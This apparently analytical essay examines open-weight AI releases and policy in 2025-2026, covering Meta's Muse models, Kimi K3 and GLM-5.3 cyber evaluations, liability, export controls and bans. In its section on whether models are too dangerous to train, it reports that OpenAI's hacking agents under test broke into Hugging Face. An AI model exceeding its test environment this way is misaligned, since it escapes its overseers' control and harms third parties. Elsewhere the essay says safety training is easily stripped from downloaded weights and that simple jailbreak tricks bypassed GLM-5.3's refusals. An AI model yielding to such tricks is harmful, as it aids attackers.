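In his 2024 letter Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year, but they weren't. On 30 July 2025 he published another letter, about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and works for each individual. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reprinted the passage, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took it as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less.

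In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. At first only selected partners had API access, which made the model more closed than those its rivals sold, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later.

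He kept the promise within months. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and said it would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published that day, returned to Howard's theme, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Meta released the Muse Spark weights on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and says that it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Llama 3.1 had mostly run on rented servers, whose owners could see which model a customer was using, but nobody else can see which model someone runs on a computer at home.

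Competition seems to explain more of this sequence than safety does. Version 1.2 came after the model that Meta had kept closed in April, so a worry about capability should have made Meta more reluctant in October. Better testing in between might account for part of the change. But Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, points out that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness sets the company apart from both and gives it an argument to make in Washington against Chinese rivals. Skeptics said much the same about Llama in 2024.

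This complicates the argument from concentration of power. If the public gets a strong American open model only when that suits Meta, Meta keeps much of the power that openness was meant to spread. The public does benefit here from the fact that a release can't be undone, because people who had downloaded Llama 3.1 still had it during the months when Meta's best model was closed.

Meta now makes safety claims of the kind Ladish asked for. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Palisade cheaply removed such training from Llama 2, and Meta's announcement recommends a tool for training the new model further but does not mention a test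 with the refusals removed. Meta put detailed results in a document that accompanies the weights and promised the full evaluation report later, too late for anyone who found a serious fault in it to stop the release.

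## Chinese open-weight models in 2026 and the rules proposed for them

The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so Meta could call Muse Spark Open only the most capable US open-weight model. When Piper wrote her article, the company to watch was Meta, which Congress or California could regulate, but neither has much power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

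Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by the 27th. Two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights were released and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that nobody was defending. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

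In a second test the models had to write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never produced the most serious kind, which lets attackers run their own code on the target. The best American models did so in about half of the 41 tasks.

Moonshot released the weights anyway. Forkast puts them at 1.4 terabytes, about eleven times the size of the largest Llama 2. Few people own a computer that can run a model that big, but a criminal group can rent one.

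Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this delay with the permanent rule at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations must register before using the models best at writing exploits.

Z.ai writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". This can't have been a complete surprise, since the company had trained the model on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8% and 83.6%), but much worse at exploiting flaws (54.4 against 78.0 and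 76.5). Its predecessor GLM-5.2, two months older, had scored 24.4 on the exploitation test.

The security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

### How far behind the open models are

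AISI measures the capability gap by finding the closed model that does about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI trusts that comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

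Figures for general ability are similar. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June, equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI had estimated from an index of many benchmarks that open-weight models trailed by three months on average. Some of the difference may come from what each group tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that open models fall short more in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge, so a test of short questions would make them look closer to the frontier.

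A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match them. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 had comparable skills within five months.

Frontier models have since improved again. On 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which nobody had planted a flaw. If the gap between frontier and open-weight models stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will do the same between April and July 2027.

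### The quarrel over GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the model can build complete exploits on its own and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards". Simple tricks got past its refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same tricks failed against Claude. They concede that defenders can use the model too.

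The comparison with Claude is good advertising, but it matters less than it seems to because people who download a model can train its refusals away. Better refusals would mainly have stopped those who did not bother to remove them. Anthropic's finding about the model's ability is more important. CAISI had reached a similar view of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier, and Irregular's result also supports the finding.

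Anthropic has a financial interest in the matter, since it sells hosted access and loses money whenever a customer switches to a cheap open model. It may also have a grievance, since the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, or training on their output. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes K3's results as consistent with the accusation.

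The companies on the other side had made their case before GLM-5.3 existed, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July with more than 200 signatories. The signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions".

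The signatories' financial interests are just as clear. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers, and startups avoid paying for closed models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although their best models are closed. Anthropic did not sign. Some signatories would argue for open models even if they had no money at stake, and people with nothing to sell make the same argument. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Seger, who now works at the Tony Blair Institute, as saying that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power.

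The third party is the Republican chairs of two House committees, who published a report on 20 November on American companies that use Chinese models. Its examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, and DoorDash had signed the July letter. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* in The Record, the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Being tough on China is popular in both parties, but these two chairs will lose their posts in January, when the Democrats take over the House.

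The chairs worry that a model, or dependence on its maker, might harm its users, whereas Piper worried that users might misuse the model. A rule that addresses one of these dangers may do nothing about the other.

### What attackers did in the autumn

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and defends open models, treated GLM-5.3 as a test of the predictions. More than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence of harm, and he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had been open-weight from April. A rush of serious software flaws, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. Because Interconnects had signed the July letter, his doubts are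 stronger evidence than his defence.

Lambert describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, as he says, but criminals are good at that.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that hacking software first built for testing defences is now widely available and that attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide access to hosted models, so the agency blamed open models for at most part of the rise, and it did not say how much. It also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker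 no new capability, although AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but it also fits Kimi K3, the hacking software and the resellers, so it does not show that any one of them was responsible. The NCSC's account supports Lambert's claim that a release speeds up existing trouble rather than creating a new kind. That speed may still be the whole problem for a hospital that is slow to install updates.

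Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud and surveillance, among other things. Criminals evidently try to use closed models too, though in these cases Anthropic could intervene and warn the authorities.

### Testing before release

When Piper wrote, many researchers wanted models audited before release. The most thorough published example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained a version of the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. This version did worse in both fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI's policy treats as high risk.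 It was slightly more capable than other open-weight models in biology, but not substantially more capable in hacking. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is the right design, because it measures what a determined attacker could get from the weights. GLM-5.3 shows why it is not enough to test a model with its refusals removed. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvements came from later training, which more than doubled its score for exploiting flaws. Someone who had tested GLM-5.2 without its refusals in June would have badly underestimated what further training could do. Even OpenAI's kind of test is limited by the testers' skill, and an attacker two years later will have better methods.

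Testers outside China can warn people about a model, but only the Chinese government can order K3's developer or Z.ai to delay a release. AISI and CAISI examined K3 four days before its weights were due and found that its safeguards did not prevent attacks. Z.ai chose its own testers and set its own two-week limit.

### Liability

California came close to the kind of law that Critch wanted. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that a model did not cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and the attorney general could have sued those who failed. The duty extended to altered copies unless somebody had spent more than $10 million on the alteration. The original developer would therefore have stayed responsible if a stranger removed the safeguards as cheaply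 as Palisade did, which answers Piper's question about who is at fault, at least for the largest harms.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that the bill would punish developers for what others did, and that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would discourage people from building on open models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the shutdown rule did not cover copies outside the developer's control. He was right about the text, but the duty of care still covered cheap alterations, and a cautious company might well have decided it was safest to publish nothing. Whether that counts as a fault in the bill or as its purpose depends on how dangerous one thinks the next model is. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used where the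 stakes were high.

Such a law would do very little against Z.ai. An American court might accept a case, but the victim would have to prove which model the attacker had used and then collect the money in China. Lawmakers could instead put liability on the American firms that host Chinese weights or build products on them. That would give those firms a reason to be careful, but attackers can keep a private copy of the weights. If the law made American developers more cautious without affecting Chinese ones, it would also push users towards the Chinese models. That fear is behind the July letter's warning about driving innovation overseas.

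### Too dangerous to train?

Cotra told Piper that most systems too dangerous to open-source were probably too dangerous to train at all. Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of this claim. In April, Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Anthropic had put the model to good use for about five months when GLM-5.3 arrived, so at least one important model was too dangerous to open-source but still worth training, a combination Cotra thought was rare.

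Some evidence also supports her view. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody had published or stolen the agents' weights. Keeping a model on the developer's own servers doesn't protect against a model that breaks out of its test, but not training the model would prevent that danger.

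Cotra also worried about leaks. A thief who steals a closed model gains only the time until someone publishes an equally good one, which in this case was about five months. Those are the worst months in which to lose it, however, because defenders have barely started to prepare. Leaks therefore matter most when a closed model has just jumped ahead, and releases matter more once the open models have caught up. Distillation is a slower kind of leak. If Chinese companies learn from the output of American models, then training a stronger American model also brings forward the open one that everybody is preparing for, and part of the head start is an illusion. (Kratsios accused Moonshot, not Z.ai, and nobody has shown how much distillation shortened the gap.)

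In June Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that holding back closed models no longer achieved much. The best open model then matched the closed models of February, not Mythos, so he was about two months early. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, which is useful when defenders can act on it. Software companies can fix 10,000 flaws in a few months if they work hard, although their customers still have to install the fixes. Five months' warning of a model that could help design a pathogen would be much less useful, because a vaccine takes longer. Cotra's claim looks too strong for the hacking models of 2026 but more plausible for biology.

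### Bans, export controls and American alternatives

The bluntest option is to ban Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI in January 2025, but Congress has not passed it. A ban would keep law-abiding companies from using GLM-5.3, which might satisfy the House chairs, but it would not stop a ransomware gang from using it. Hugging Face's page for the model shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

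Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Four days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. The government had restricted models whose developer could watch for misuse, just as a model that nobody could watch became available. Fable later returned, and by November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2.

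Khawam argues that controls work only at the right chokepoints. Finished weights are a poor one because they are easy to copy. Chips are a better one, and the United States has limited sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, under rules it has changed several times. These limits do nothing about existing models such as GLM-5.3. They may slow the next Chinese model, though the narrowing gap suggests that they have not slowed recent ones enough to matter much.

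Limits on government use are further along. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek, a chatbot from another Chinese developer, from state devices in early 2025. In that December's defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to keep the company's AI off its systems. The House chairs recommend going further and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban makes sense if the concern is hidden flaws in the models or dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not stop attackers from using the models.

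The House chairs and the companies behind the July letter agree that America should publish better open models of its own. OpenAI and Meta have already begun. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) proposes combining this with wide, monitored access to closed models. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips and control the software under attack. His plan would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models. But criminals could still choose whichever open model suited them best, so American developers would still have to avoid publishing anything more dangerous than what is already available.

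None of these measures removes existing copies of GLM-5.3. The NCSC's advice on 1 December, which did not depend on any of these measures, was for organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.
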